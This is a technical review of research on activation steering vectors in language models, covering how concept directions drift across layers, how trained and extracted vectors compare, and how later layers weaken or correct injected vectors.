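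To decide which layers to compare, Henry divides each model's layers into regions, separately for each concept. He computes a separation score at each layer, which is the distance between the two groups' means divided by the typical spread within the groups. This score rises and falls across the layers. Each region surrounds one peak and ends at the low point before the next, so together the regions cover the whole network. A concept has 2.21 regions per model on average, and 113 of the 493 concept-model combinations have only one.

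The mean cosine between the directions at a region's first and last layers is 0.285. The cosine is below 0.5 in 91.5 per cent of the combinations and below 0.1 in 15.4 per cent. Model averages range from 0.10 in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.49 in Qwen2.5-3B, and Llama 3.1 8B averages 0.21.

To see how much of this could be estimation error, Henry split the examples in half and computed the direction from each half at the same layer. Across seven models, the two directions had a mean cosine of 0.970. This noise floor is roughly the cosine we would see between layers if the direction did not change. But Henry measured it at the layer where the concept separates best, and estimates of the direction at a region's first layer are probably noisier.

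How noisy would the first layer have to be to explain the whole result? If two halves agree with cosine $r$, each estimate has a cosine of about $\sqrt{r}$ with the underlying direction. With no real change and independent errors, the cosine between a region's first and last layers would be about

$$\sqrt{r_{\text{first}} \times r_{\text{last}}}.$$

With $r_{\text{last}} = 0.97$, getting a cosine of 0.285 would require $r_{\text{first}}$ to be about 0.08, so the estimate at the region's first layer would have to be almost pure noise. This might be true in some cases, because the regions cover the whole network and 493 of the 1,091 start at the model's first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the text. A low cosine there may mean that the concept's direction formed inside the region, rather than that an existing direction turned.

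The mean of 0.285 also depends on how the method divides the layers. A concept's direction can change more across a wider region, and a region's cosine correlates with its width at −0.53. Different settings for finding peaks could therefore change the mean even if the models stayed the same. The largest change between two neighbouring layers is a better measure because it hardly depends on width. The cosine across that step averages about 0.62, so some of the drift is abrupt.

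For Gemma 2 2B, the directions estimated from the two halves of the examples agreed at only 0.760. Its concepts are easy to detect, but each is spread over many more dimensions, which makes the difference in means harder to estimate. By one extrapolation, it would need about 15 times as many examples as GPT-2 for an equally stable direction. Low similarity between its layers is therefore weaker evidence of drift, and a steering vector built from a few hundred examples may be poor at any layer.

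### Does the direction settle?

Henry argues that a concept's direction rotates while the concept forms, then settles at the end of that region of layers. The evidence for settling is the cosine similarity between the direction at a region's last layer and the direction at the next layer, which averages 0.828 across the 598 regions that have a next layer. The other 493 regions end at the model's last layer, so the method compares that layer with itself and gets exactly 1. The first version of the paper reported a mean of 0.942, partly because it included such cases.

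The direction is modestly stable across a single layer, with a cosine of 0.828 (an angle of 34 degrees), well below the noise floor of 0.970. If every later layer turned the direction by the same amount, each time in an unrelated way, the cosine would be 0.39 after five layers and 0.15 after ten. Henry did not measure the change beyond the first step, and the second version withdraws the earlier claim that the direction stays stable through the remaining layers.

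Henry also tested whether the layer just after a region is an especially good place to find the concept. The test removes the concept's direction from the activations at that layer and measures how much this reduces the separation between the two groups at the end of the model. Removing the concept's direction reduced the separation by 66 per cent on average, while removing a random direction reduced it by 0.07 per cent, so the concept's direction carries much of the difference between the groups. Removing it just after each region worked better than removing it at the region's peak in 341 of the 493 combinations.

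This advantage could be due to depth, because removing the difference later leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild it. The first version controlled for depth and still found a large advantage for the layer after the region, but it unfairly compared removal at the layers after all the regions (2.57 layers on average) with removal at a single control layer, matched in depth to the shallowest of them. When Henry matched each of these layers with a control layer at a similar depth, the layers after the regions did better in only 263 of 493 combinations (53 per cent), which is indistinguishable from chance. The end of a region is therefore no better a place to extract a vector than other layers at a similar depth.

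Henry, the paper's only author, withdrew several other conclusions in the second version, including the claim that the results depend on a model's size or type of attention. The finding of large drift remained, though the mean cosine rose from 0.233 to 0.285. A replication by another group, with a noise floor for the first layers, would make the size of the effect more certain.

Henry takes the absolute value of every cosine, so a direction that reversed completely between two layers would count as unchanged. Henry's reason is that the sign depends only on which group of examples the researcher calls positive. But if the researcher uses the same labels at every layer, the sign is meaningful, and adding a reversed vector would steer the model the wrong way. The published averages can't show how often directions reverse.

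### Directions that turn together

Kocielnik and colleagues measured how much the directions of vectors they also used for steering changed from layer to layer. They built vectors for risk-taking in nine ways, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The sources included instructions to take maximum risks, descriptions of thrill-seeking people, and situations in which the model had chosen more or less risk. They injected each vector at about every second layer across the middle of the network, always using the version extracted at that layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the widest range of layers ran from 8 to 22.

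Within this band, vectors built the same way two layers apart had an absolute cosine of about 0.5, and at eight layers apart the similarity was close to chance. Both results held in all four models and for every family of methods. They are roughly what a series of unrelated turns would give, since a similarity that halved every two layers would fall to 0.06 after eight. Sinii and colleagues found that vectors trained separately at each layer also become less similar with distance.

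Some of the residual stream changes more slowly than this. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) measured the average residual stream vector over ordinary text. Its cosine similarity was about 0.97 between layers four apart and 0.81 between layers 6 and 22, but only 0.24 between layers 6 and 30. A difference in means subtracts whatever the two groups of examples share, including most of this average. Raw activations still contain it, so comparing them between layers would make a concept's direction look more stable than it is.

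The angles between different risk vectors at the same layer changed much less from layer to layer than the vectors themselves did. For example, suppose two vectors at one layer are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.6. If both are rotated by 90 degrees at a later layer, they become (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6). Each is now perpendicular to its earlier version, but the cosine between them is still 0.6.

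Kocielnik and colleagues compared the vectors from every pair of methods at each layer. The families of methods that the two vectors came from explained 60 per cent of the variation in their similarity. Relative depth explained a further 4.5 per cent and the choice of model 0.6 per cent. At every depth, vectors built from the model's own choices were almost perpendicular to those built from descriptions of a person. Vectors built from different descriptions became more alike between a quarter and half of the way through the network, and their similarity then stayed about the same.

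If the whole set of vectors turns together, a single linear map might convert all of them from one layer to another. The stable angles between the vectors make such a map more plausible but don't prove that it exists, because each layer could instead add new vectors with similar angles between them, without converting the old ones.

### Vectors that stay similar over many layers

One of the nine methods, the persona vector, gave a much more stable direction than the others. To compute it, Kocielnik and colleagues had the model answer in the role of a "risk-seeking and bold" character or its opposite, and averaged the activations over its replies. Vectors from layers 14 to 16 apart still had an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.4 to 0.5.

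Some vectors in another study stayed even more similar. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) steered models to say in their written reasoning that the prompt contained a hint, such as an answer attributed to a Stanford professor. They computed each vector by subtracting the average activation over replies that did not mention the hint from the average over replies that did. For each type of hint, they used the layer where a probe best predicted whether the model would mention it, so vectors for different hints came from different layers.

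In Gemma 3 12B, which has 48 layers, the vector for the professor's answer came from layer 15 and the vector for an unethically obtained tip came from layer 41. Their cosine similarity was 0.82, even though they were for different hints and came from layers 26 apart. The vector for a hint hidden in metadata, from layer 12, had a cosine similarity of 0.65 with the first and 0.49 with the second. A fourth vector, from layer 7, had slightly negative cosine similarities with all three.

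The same study built vectors for the professor's answer from different sets of questions. The vectors from layers 10, 15 and 27 of Gemma 3 12B had cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.91 with each other, while the vector from layer 3 had similarities of 0.04 to 0.17 with them. This fits the Llama 2 finding that directions change more in the first half of the network, but the comparisons don't isolate the effect of the layer, because the questions or hints changed too. The layer-27 vector also shares data with the others, because the study built it from all three sets of questions combined.

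The stable vectors in both studies are averages over whole replies, whereas most measurements that show rapid drift come from a single token:

| Vectors | Tokens used | Layers compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 concepts, 29 models | Last token of a paragraph | First and last layer of a region | 0.285 |
| Risk-taking, most methods | Last token of the prompt | Two apart | about 0.5 |
| Risk-taking, most methods | Last token of the prompt | Eight apart | near chance |
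| Risk-taking, persona method | Average over replies | 14 to 16 apart | about 0.4–0.5 |
| Mentioning a hint, Gemma 3 12B | Average over replies | Layers 15 and 41 | 0.82 |

A plausible reason for the difference is that the activation at a single token contains much information specific to predicting the next token, and this information changes quickly in layers closer to the output. Averaging over hundreds of tokens would cancel most of it. No study in the table extracts the same concept both ways in the same model, so the difference could also come from the concepts or the models.

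High similarity may also come from something other than the intended concept. In the smaller Gemma 3 4B, two hint vectors from layers 15 and 33 had a cosine of −0.84, which would count as a strong match if only the absolute value were used. If both vectors represented only mentioning a hint, they should not point in nearly opposite directions. Replies that mention a hint may also differ from other replies in length or style, for example, and that difference could be in opposite directions for the two hints.

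### When similarity fails to predict steering

The cosine between a concept's vectors at two layers can be low even when the later vector still contains all of the earlier one. Suppose $v_{13}$ has length 1 and layers 14 to 20 add only perpendicular contributions, with a total length of 3.2. The cosine between $v_{13}$ and $v_{20}$ is then 0.3, yet $v_{20}$ still contains all of $v_{13}$. A later layer that reads along the old direction gets the same value as before, although layer normalization may shrink it. The same cosine could also arise if later layers had cancelled most of $v_{13}$ and built something else.

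The dot product of the two vectors, divided by the squared length of the earlier one, separates these cases. It is 1 if the earlier vector fully remains and 0 if nothing remains along its direction. Studies that report only cosines omit this ratio. For the toy cheerfulness vectors from layers 10 and 20, (3, −1, 0) and (2, 1, 2), it is 5/10, so half of the earlier vector remains.

An injected vector can also work without matching the concept's direction at the layer where it is added, as the layer-13 vector from Llama 2 did at earlier layers. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) gives a similar example from Gemma 2 9B, using features from sparse autoencoders to steer how the model handles prompts that contradict what it learned in training. The most important feature was at layer 28, and the features most similar to it were in adjacent layers.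 But the layer-28 vector had a comparably strong effect when added at earlier layers.

A vector's effect on behaviour depends on how strongly later layers respond to it, which cosine similarity doesn't measure. For example, a later layer that responds only to the first number in the stream would be affected equally by (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), even though their cosine is just 0.1. The same layer would not be affected by (0, 3, 0), which has a cosine of 0.95 with (1, 3, 0). In real models, too, a small part of a vector can produce most of the effect. In the concept-swapping experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the effective part typically held 6 to 7 per cent of a concept vector's variance. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.3 have 9 per cent of their squared length in common, which could include all of the effective part or none of it.

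Nguyen, Cox and colleagues found that the cosine between two vectors was sometimes a poor guide to their effects on behaviour. At layer 15 of Gemma 3 12B, they compared difference-in-means vectors with vectors optimised to make the model mention the professor's answer. The two kinds of vector had similar effects, although the cosines between them were at most 0.04 in absolute value. The vector from layer 3 also made the model mention hints more often on a set of questions whose own vector was almost perpendicular to it. In Qwen3.5 9B, vectors from different sets of questions had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, but steering had almost no effect on two of the three sets.

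In the risk-taking experiments, the persona vector was the most stable across layers, but at the main steering strength it did not measurably change how much risk any of the four models took in two gambling-style tasks. Vectors built from the models' own choices drifted to near-chance similarity within eight layers, yet they changed behaviour in every model and both tasks. Kocielnik and colleagues injected each layer's own version of a vector, so drift could not weaken the effect of the choice-based vectors as it might weaken that of a single vector used throughout the band.

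Henry mentions a small pilot experiment on steering sentiment in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in which drift did seem to matter. In the early and middle regions, steering at a single point was stronger with the direction from the end of the region. In the deep region, that one direction had almost no effect, while separate directions for each layer had the strongest effect in the pilot. This is consistent with late layers no longer responding to an outdated direction. However, the pilot covered one concept in one model, nobody checked separately whether the most strongly steered text was coherent, and injecting at several layers may also have increased the total dose.

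## Steering vectors trained separately at each layer

When an extracted vector fails at some layer, a better vector might still have worked there. Sinii and colleagues tested this more directly by training vectors with reinforcement learning, one per run, at each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B (28 layers) and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (32 layers).

The model attempted each mathematics problem 16 times, and a program checked the answers. Reinforcement learning then made each attempt more or less likely according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for that problem. For example, if correct answers earn a reward of 1, wrong answers earn 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training therefore adjusts the vector to make correct attempts more likely.

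The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, and the share of the gain from training vectors at all layers together.

| Trained vector added at | Qwen accuracy (%) | Share of gain | Llama accuracy (%) | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | 14.3 | 0% | 11.7 | 0% |
| First layer | 35.1 | 73% | 21.0 | 66% |
| Best single layer | 40.1 (layer 16) | 90% | 24.7 (layer 9) | 92% |
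| Three quarters of the way through | 37.5 (layer 21) | 81% | 21.4 (layer 24) | 69% |
| Second-to-last layer | 36.9 | 79% | 20.1 | 60% |
| Last layer | 29.4 | 53% | 14.7 | 21% |
| All layers | 42.9 | 100% | 25.8 | 100% |

Steering at any single layer raised average accuracy in both models, but no single layer matched steering at all layers together, which came within a point of retraining the whole model. The best layers were still away from both ends of the model, but accuracy dropped much more gradually on either side of them than in most sweeps with extracted vectors.

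Part of this comes from how the model picks its tokens. In these tests, it sampled each token at random according to its probabilities. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, the unsteered models already score 24.8 and 21.5, so much of Llama's gain could come from making its choices less random. With greedy decoding, the vectors from the first half of Llama's layers average 24.6 and those from the second half 22.7. The vectors at layers 24, 28 and 31 bring negligible gains. One AIME problem moves the six-benchmark average by about half a point, so single layers are hard to rank, but the difference between the halves suggests an effective band.

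Late-layer vectors work better in Qwen. Its last-layer vector scores 38.7 with greedy decoding, and vectors at several middle layers match all-layer steering. Sinii and colleagues suggest that single-layer vectors target the right mechanisms but can't make the model's choices certain enough to do as well under random sampling.

### A gap between two good layers

In Qwen, accuracy drops from 35.5 at layer 22 to about 21 at layers 23 and 24, then recovers to 38.2 at layer 25. To find the cause, Sinii and colleagues trained vectors at points between the MLP blocks of layers 24 and 25. Accuracy largely recovered when they added the vector just after the normalization step at the start of layer 25. Something about that step limits the effect of vectors added before it.

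The change that the layer-23 vector causes at layer 24 has a cosine similarity of 0.68 with the vector trained at layer 24, the closest match between neighbouring layers in the model. The corresponding figure for layers 24 and 25 is 0.17, the lowest. Training thus found a different, worse solution on one side of the normalization step.

A better vector might still exist at layer 23, since the residual stream carries whatever is injected there past layer 25. Injecting the layer-25 vector at layer 23 would be a simple check. Whatever the cause, the gap shows that a layer can steer badly even when the layers on both sides steer well, so a sweep that tests only every fourth or fifth layer can be misleading.

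### How the last two layers raise the score

No layers remain to process a vector added after the last one. It can only change the logits, and if we ignore the final normalization, it gives each token a fixed bonus:

$$\Delta\,\mathrm{logit}_t = u_t \cdot s$$

Here $s$ is the trained vector and $u_t$ is the row of the output matrix for token $t$. In Qwen, the last-layer vector best matched the row for "To", with a cosine of 0.37. Sinii and colleagues also measured how the vector changed the model's probabilities on 1,000 problems. The largest increases were again for "To", mostly at the first token of the reply.

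The bonus is the same at every position, but it matters only where the token was already plausible. A bonus of 2 raises a probability from 10 per cent to 45 per cent, but from 0.01 per cent to only 0.07 per cent. "To" is a natural way to begin a solution but is rarely likely in the middle of a calculation.

Sinii and colleagues then removed the vector and added "To" to the end of each prompt. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about 75 per cent of the gain from the last-layer vector. Starting with "To" presumably leads the model into a worked solution ("To find the area, we first..."). In Llama, the last-layer vector wasn't closely aligned with any token (the highest cosine similarity was 0.12), but it mainly promoted "Step" as the first token. Adding "Step" to the prompt also helped, and with greedy decoding it worked better than the vector, perhaps because the vector keeps disturbing later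 tokens. Vectors trained on a different set of problems favoured the same two openings.

The last layer can therefore have a large effect on a long answer without contributing to the reasoning. A late injection passes through few layers before the model chooses the current token. But once the model has written "To", that token goes back in at the first layer, and its influence passes through every layer as the model writes the rest of the answer.

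The second-to-last vector affects more than the opening of the response. Only one layer remains after it, so Sinii and colleagues tested which parts of that layer contributed to its effect by adding the vector at different points within the layer. In Qwen, adding it after the attention block kept over half of the gain, so the MLP was the main contributor. Adding it after the whole layer had only about as much effect as the last-layer vector.

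Most of the rest of the gain came through one attention head, but not because the vector changed where the head looked. A head takes a weighted average over tokens, with weights $a_j$ that add up to 1. If the same vector $s$ is part of what the head reads from every token, the average simply passes it on:

$$\sum_j a_j\,(x_j + s)W = \sum_j a_j x_j W + sW$$

The head adds the constant $sW$ to the residual stream for every prompt, and the MLP then receives it as input. A vector trained directly at the point between attention and the MLP did about as well, at 38.8 compared with 36.9. In Llama, about 70 per cent of the gain remained when the vector bypassed attention, and no single head accounted for the rest.

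In Qwen, this vector promotes "To" as well, along with words for working through a problem, such as "calculations" instead of "solution", and the symbols that begin a Python comment. These choices may keep the model from finishing too early.

### Does an early vector turn into a later one?

Vectors trained at many layers reach similar scores, so an early vector might turn into the vector trained at a later layer as it moves through the network. Sinii and colleagues tested this by measuring how each injected vector shifts the residual stream at every later layer.

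They computed two average cosines from these shifts. The first is between each token's shift and the mean shift over all tokens, which measures how consistent the effect is. The second is between each token's shift and $s_l$, the vector trained at that later layer.

Consistency falls slowly through the layers. For the vector added at Qwen's first layer, it is 0.96 one layer later, 0.52 at layer 10 and 0.31 at layer 25, then rises to 0.57 at the last layer. Across both models, all but a few values are roughly 0.3 or higher, and the lowest is 0.24, in Llama. At a cosine of 0.3, only about 9 per cent of a shift's squared length is common to all tokens, and the rest depends on the text. The same vector evidently affects the later layers differently in different contexts.

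The similarity to later trained vectors falls much faster. The shift from Qwen's layer-14 vector has a cosine similarity of 0.53 with the layer-15 vector, 0.23 with the layer-17 vector and 0.11 with the layer-20 vector. In Llama, the similarity is only 0.29 after a single layer. Even 0.11 is several times the chance level, but far too low for the early vector to have turned into the later one. Sinii and colleagues conclude that steering at different layers relies on different mechanisms.

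Their measurements at the final layer complicate this conclusion. In Qwen, they compared the mean shifts that vectors from different layers cause there. The shifts fall into three groups by source layer: layers 0 to 17, layers 18 to 26, and the last layer. Any two shifts from the first two groups have a cosine of at least 0.75, while the last layer's shift has a cosine of only about 0.21 with the others. Vectors added at the first 27 layers therefore push the output in a similar average direction, even though none of them turns into another as it passes through the later layers.

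The vectors may therefore start different processes that lead to much the same result. But the mean shift leaves out everything that varies with the text. For the first-layer vector, the mean makes up only about a third of the shift's squared length at the end (0.57²), so the rest could still differ a great deal between injection layers.

### Perpendicular vectors with the same effect

Many different directions may produce the same behaviour, since a later layer may respond to only a small part of each vector. A low cosine between two vectors may therefore not be good evidence that they work through different mechanisms.

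Sinii and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment that found more than 800 mutually perpendicular vectors that make a small Qwen model write code. The experiment began with one vector at layer 8. Each later vector had to reproduce the first one's effect on the activations at layer 16 while staying perpendicular to all earlier vectors.

The squared cosines between any one direction and a set of mutually perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so among 800 such vectors the typical cosine with that direction is at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. If the effect did depend on a single direction, nearly all of a typical vector would contribute nothing to it, and the vectors would have to be long to compensate. The vectors in the experiment were indeed almost three times as long as the original, and they stopped producing code when shrunk to its length. They may also have worked by pushing the model into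 states it doesn't normally reach.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a general reason to expect many equivalent vectors. If the later layers and the output matrix together ignore some direction $v_0$, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

and adding any amount of $v_0$ leaves the output unchanged, at least for small injections. To count as equivalent in general, $v_0$ would have to be invisible on every prompt, since the Jacobian $J$ depends on the prompt.

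Their experiments support a weaker claim. At the middle layer of a Llama and a Qwen model, they added a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector and found little change in five traits, such as politeness. Because the original vector was still there, this shows that an irrelevant addition has little effect on steering, but it doesn't show that a perpendicular vector can replace the original. In another test, they compared difference-in-means vectors with vectors along the direction in which activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54 but similar scores. The scores would also be similar if neither vector changed the sentiment much.

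At layers 14 and 15, Sinii and colleagues trained a second vector for mathematics perpendicular to the first, and a third perpendicular to both. Accuracy fell with each new vector. This makes it less likely that the vectors at different layers are arbitrary picks from a large set of equally good ones. Some arbitrariness is still possible, because a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the original might do just as well.

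Repeating the training at one layer would show how much runs differ by chance. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained five vectors at the middle layer for each of seven word and classification tasks. Vectors for the same task were clearly similar and vectors for different tasks mostly were not, although the similarity within a task was only moderate in Llama 3.1 8B. The mathematics vectors have no such baseline, so part of the low match between neighbouring layers could be due to variation between runs.

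Trained vectors can also keep some of their effect in related models, which suggests that the effect isn't specific to one training run. Sinii and colleagues moved sets of all-layer vectors between models of the same size and family. Vectors trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the instruction-tuned version 74 per cent of the gain from its own vectors. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the base Qwen2.5-7B 74 per cent of the gain, but they made the instruction-tuned version slightly worse.

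### Trained and extracted vectors at the same layers

The mathematics experiments include no extracted vectors, so they can't show how much training helps at each layer. Yang, Cho and colleagues compared trained and extracted vectors. They trained a vector at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B to maximise the probability of the correct answer, and added it at the last token of a prompt without examples. The extracted vectors were task vectors and function vectors from prompts with eight examples.

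The trained vectors did better than the extracted ones at every layer. At layer 16, they reached an average accuracy of 83.5 per cent, against 37.8 per cent for task vectors and 37.3 per cent for function vectors. At early layers, they matched or beat the eight-example prompts. Their advantage over the extracted vectors was greatest at late layers, where the extracted vectors barely worked. The pattern was the same in four other Llama models. Yang, Cho and colleagues argue that these results challenge the idea that the model can't use a vector injected beyond a certain depth.

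But accuracy with trained vectors still declined with depth, and the late vectors may work in a simpler way. When Yang, Cho and colleagues applied the output matrix to the vectors, the early ones mapped to unrelated tokens and the late ones to words such as the task's labels. If a late vector favours both "positive" and "negative" for a film review, the model's earlier processing can still determine which one it outputs. A vector that works this way could not supply the right capital for every country. Four of the seven tasks have a small set of labels, and those tasks may account for much of the accuracy at late layers.

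The vectors depend heavily on the labels. A vector trained at the middle layer to judge whether one sentence follows from another reached 46 per cent on a second task with the same "true" and "false" labels, but at most 1.3 per cent on five other tasks.

Trained vectors don't always work better than extracted ones. In Gemma 3 12B, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues got similar results from extracted and trained hint vectors. On one set of questions, both kinds raised the rate at which the model mentioned hints by 24 to 28 percentage points. They did not compare the methods at other layers.

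A trained vector also can't do everything that changing a model's weights can. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), trained steering vectors gave an image generator a larger gain than two comparison models had achieved through reinforcement learning. But the vectors did worse than supervised training at teaching the model a subject it could not already draw. A trained vector may therefore perform poorly because the model lacks the ability, regardless of the layer.

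The lower edge of the band seems to be the part that depends most on how the vectors are extracted. At the first layer, where extracted vectors seldom steer behaviour well, trained vectors gave about two thirds of the all-layer gain in Llama and almost three quarters in Qwen. A difference in means can contain only what the model has computed by that layer, whereas training uses gradients from the output. For a small injection, the vector's gradient is proportional to $J^{\top}g$, so it depends on what all the later layers respond to. An early layer can therefore be a good place to inject a vector even if the model does not yet represent anything like the concept there.

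How steering vectors are extracted only partly explains why steering becomes less effective in later layers. Better vectors extend the range of effective layers later into the model, but their effect still weakens there, and some of the remaining effect comes from making particular output words more likely.

This evidence comes from mathematics problems in two models and from tasks with short answers in a few more. Yang, Cho and colleagues also trained vectors for the myopic-reward behaviour, but only at the middle layer, where they beat extracted vectors in free text. The missing test for behaviours like this is to train vectors in Llama 2 7B at layers after 17, where the vector extracted at layer 13 loses most of its effect. If the trained vectors changed free-text answers at those layers without merely making certain words more likely, the drop would be due to the extracted vector rather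 than a limit of the layers.

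## What later layers do to an injected vector

A steering vector can suit the layer where a researcher adds it and still fail, because later layers cancel it or turn it into something else. Tracing the vector through the network can reveal this. For an injection of $\alpha v$ at layer $m$, the difference between the steered and unsteered streams at layer $k$ is

$$\delta_k = \alpha v + \sum_{j=m+1}^{k} \Delta_j$$

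where $\Delta_j$ is the change in what layer $j$ adds to the stream. Taimeskhanov and colleagues split the final state of a steered model in much the same way. The first term never changes, so if the difference gets shorter along the direction of $v$, some later layers must have written against it.

### Fading along the injected direction

Hahami and colleagues followed injected vectors through the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. After the injection, the cosine similarity between the steered and unsteered streams returned towards 1. The projection of their difference onto the injected vector, which measures how much of the vector is left, decayed roughly exponentially. They conclude that the network actively weakens the disturbance.

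A drop in the projection is better evidence that later layers oppose the vector than a recovery in the cosine, because the cosine can recover even if no layer opposes the vector. Suppose a vector of length 5 is added perpendicular to a stream of length 10. The cosine between the steered and unsteered streams is then 0.89. If the unsteered stream grows to length 50 and the vector does not change, the cosine rises to 0.995. This growth cannot lower the projection onto the vector.

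A disturbance can grow even as its projection onto the injected vector falls. For example, if the difference between the steered and unsteered activations changes from (4, 0) to (1, 5), its projection onto the original vector falls from 4 to 1, but its length rises from 4 to 5.1. *Chaos in reason* (2026) measured the total size of a small disturbance to one token. The disturbance grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. An injected direction could therefore fade while its effects spread into other directions.

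*Transformer Dynamics* (2025) moved the residual stream to unusual positions at several layers and found that it tended to drift back towards its normal path, most reliably after moves at layers 7, 15 and 23. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), by contrast, an injection at layer 16 still had an orderly effect at layers 20 to 31. As the steering strength varied, the activations at these layers moved smoothly closer to those of a target dataset and then away again, and the best strength was similar at every layer.

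### Why decay does not explain the failure of late injections

Hahami and colleagues added a vector to the tokens of one sentence out of ten and asked the model which sentence it was. The model was right up to 88 per cent of the time when they injected the vector at layer 2, but did no better than chance (10 per cent) when they injected it at layers 11 to 20. When they added the vector to two sentences at different strengths, the model could pick the stronger injection up to 83 per cent of the time at layer 3, but this ability also disappeared after layer 10. They argue that late injections fail partly because the vector decays before it can affect the answer.

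Decay with distance should weaken early injections more than late ones, so it can't explain a weaker effect from late injection. For example, if the layers are numbered from 0 to 31 and each leaves 90 per cent of the vector, a vector injected at layer 2 passes through 29 more layers, which leave about 5 per cent of it. A vector injected at layer 20 passes through 11, which leave about 31 per cent. Early injections would still be weakened more if late layers cancelled more of the vector than early ones, because a vector injected early has to pass through the late layers too.

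Two other measurements in the same paper suggest a better explanation, that too few layers remain. As with image tokens, attention has to carry the evidence from the sentence to the last token, where the model answers. In a version with five sentences and an injection at layer 2, all 32 attention heads in layer 3 increased their attention most to the correct sentence. Accuracy was still 67 to 97 per cent in layers 4 to 8, but averaged only 37 per cent in layers 20 to 31, where guessing would give 20 per cent. The logit lens showed the correct answer forming more slowly, ranking first in 28 per cent of cases at layer 4, 60 per cent at layer 12 and 72 per cent at layer 20.

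Together, these results suggest that an early vector can fade without weakening the steering effect much, because attention has already copied the evidence to the last token. By layer 20, most of this copying is done, so a vector first injected there has little chance to influence it.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Both measurements used an injection at layer 2, so they don't show how attention heads respond to a vector added at layer 20. The logit lens also works poorly at early layers, so the answer may form sooner than it appears to. A smaller relative dose at late layers is a less likely cause, because Hahami and colleagues tried strengths up to 20, four times the best strength at layer 2, and the model still failed from layer 11 on. A direct test would be to inject at layer 2 and restore the sentence tokens to their unsteered state after layer 8. If the model still gave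 the right answer, the evidence must have moved to other tokens by then.

Simply asking the model whether there was an injection gives a misleading profile across layers. When Hahami and colleagues did this, the model appeared to detect 97 per cent of the strongest injections at layer 0, after they corrected for its usual preference for "no". But the early injection had only made the model more likely to say yes to anything, since it raised "yes" over "no" by 3.19 logits on this question and by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater.

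### When later layers correct an early injection

Decay does seem to explain the opposite profile, in which early injections fail and late ones work. Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *Subliminal Clocks*, a study of diffusion language models. These models start with a row of blank tokens, called masks, and fill them in over many steps, in no fixed order. The researchers asked whether the models keep track of how much of the text they have filled in.

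Rulli and colleagues divided the process into 100 stages and averaged the activations for each stage at each layer. To make a model behave as though it were at a different stage, they subtracted the average for the current stage and added the average for another. At layer 29 of 32 in LLaDA, steering towards a later stage made the model more confident in its predictions, and steering towards an earlier one made it less confident. Dream, a second model, responded similarly at layer 25 of 28. At early layers, steering had mostly the same effect as a random vector of equal length.

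To find out why, the researchers injected the vector at layer 6 of LLaDA and used probes to read the apparent stage of generation at every later layer. The probes at first gave a false stage, but their readings had almost returned to normal by the final blocks. The exception was steering towards the last stage, when the text is complete. If the model had filled in little of the text, the false reading could persist as far as layer 31. Later in generation, when the target was closer to the true stage, the layers just after the injection corrected most of the error.

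Early steering probably failed because the model can recompute its progress after the injection. The injection changes the record of how many tokens are still blank, but the masks are still in the text, and Rulli and colleagues conclude that the models recompute the signal several times. Changes in the concept's direction cannot explain the failure, since every layer received its own vector. In LLaDA, the vectors for a given stage were also closely aligned across nearly all layers.

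Something similar might happen with ordinary steering vectors. If a researcher steers a model away from refusing a harmful request, the request remains in the prompt, and later layers can attend to it again. For a trait such as cheerfulness, the prompt may contain nothing that contradicts the injection. None of the studies in this report compares the two cases, but the difference could affect how early a vector can be injected and still work.

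Injection at late layers may work for a simpler reason than a change in how the model represents its progress. Confidence depends directly on the output probabilities, which a late injection can change with little further processing. When Rulli and colleagues steered Dream towards the last stage, its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 69 to 23 per cent, largely because the model placed end-of-text tokens too early. The vector evidently also carries information about which tokens usually appear near the end.

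### Small disturbances and large ones

Later layers correct moderate errors but not extreme ones, which fits a broader finding that models resist small disturbances more than large ones. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually shifted the residual stream after the first layer from one prompt's activation to another's. The output barely changed over long stretches and then changed abruptly. This pattern was absent in untrained models and became sharper with training.

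In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether later layers' resistance to an injected vector depends on its direction. They rotated the residual stream at layer 2 towards a chosen vector, keeping its length fixed, and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer. Small rotations had little effect, but larger ones overcame this resistance. In Gemma 2 9B, difference-in-means vectors for wealth and gender had a larger effect than random directions at the same angle.

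The models also resisted mixtures of two concepts more than either concept alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe this with an exponent $p$. If $p = 2$, only the size of the disturbance matters within the plane of the two vectors, after adjusting for how sensitive the model is to each. If $p$ is greater than 2, an even mixture needs a larger dose. For two vectors that are equally effective alone, the mixture has to be larger by a factor of

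$$2^{\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{p}}.$$

Difference-in-means vectors gave a $p$ of about 2.3 across six models, so this factor is only about 1.05. Random directions gave a $p$ of about 2. The models therefore treat concept directions differently from random ones, but the advantage over a mixture is small, which only weakly supports the idea that later layers remove noise and let meaningful vectors through.

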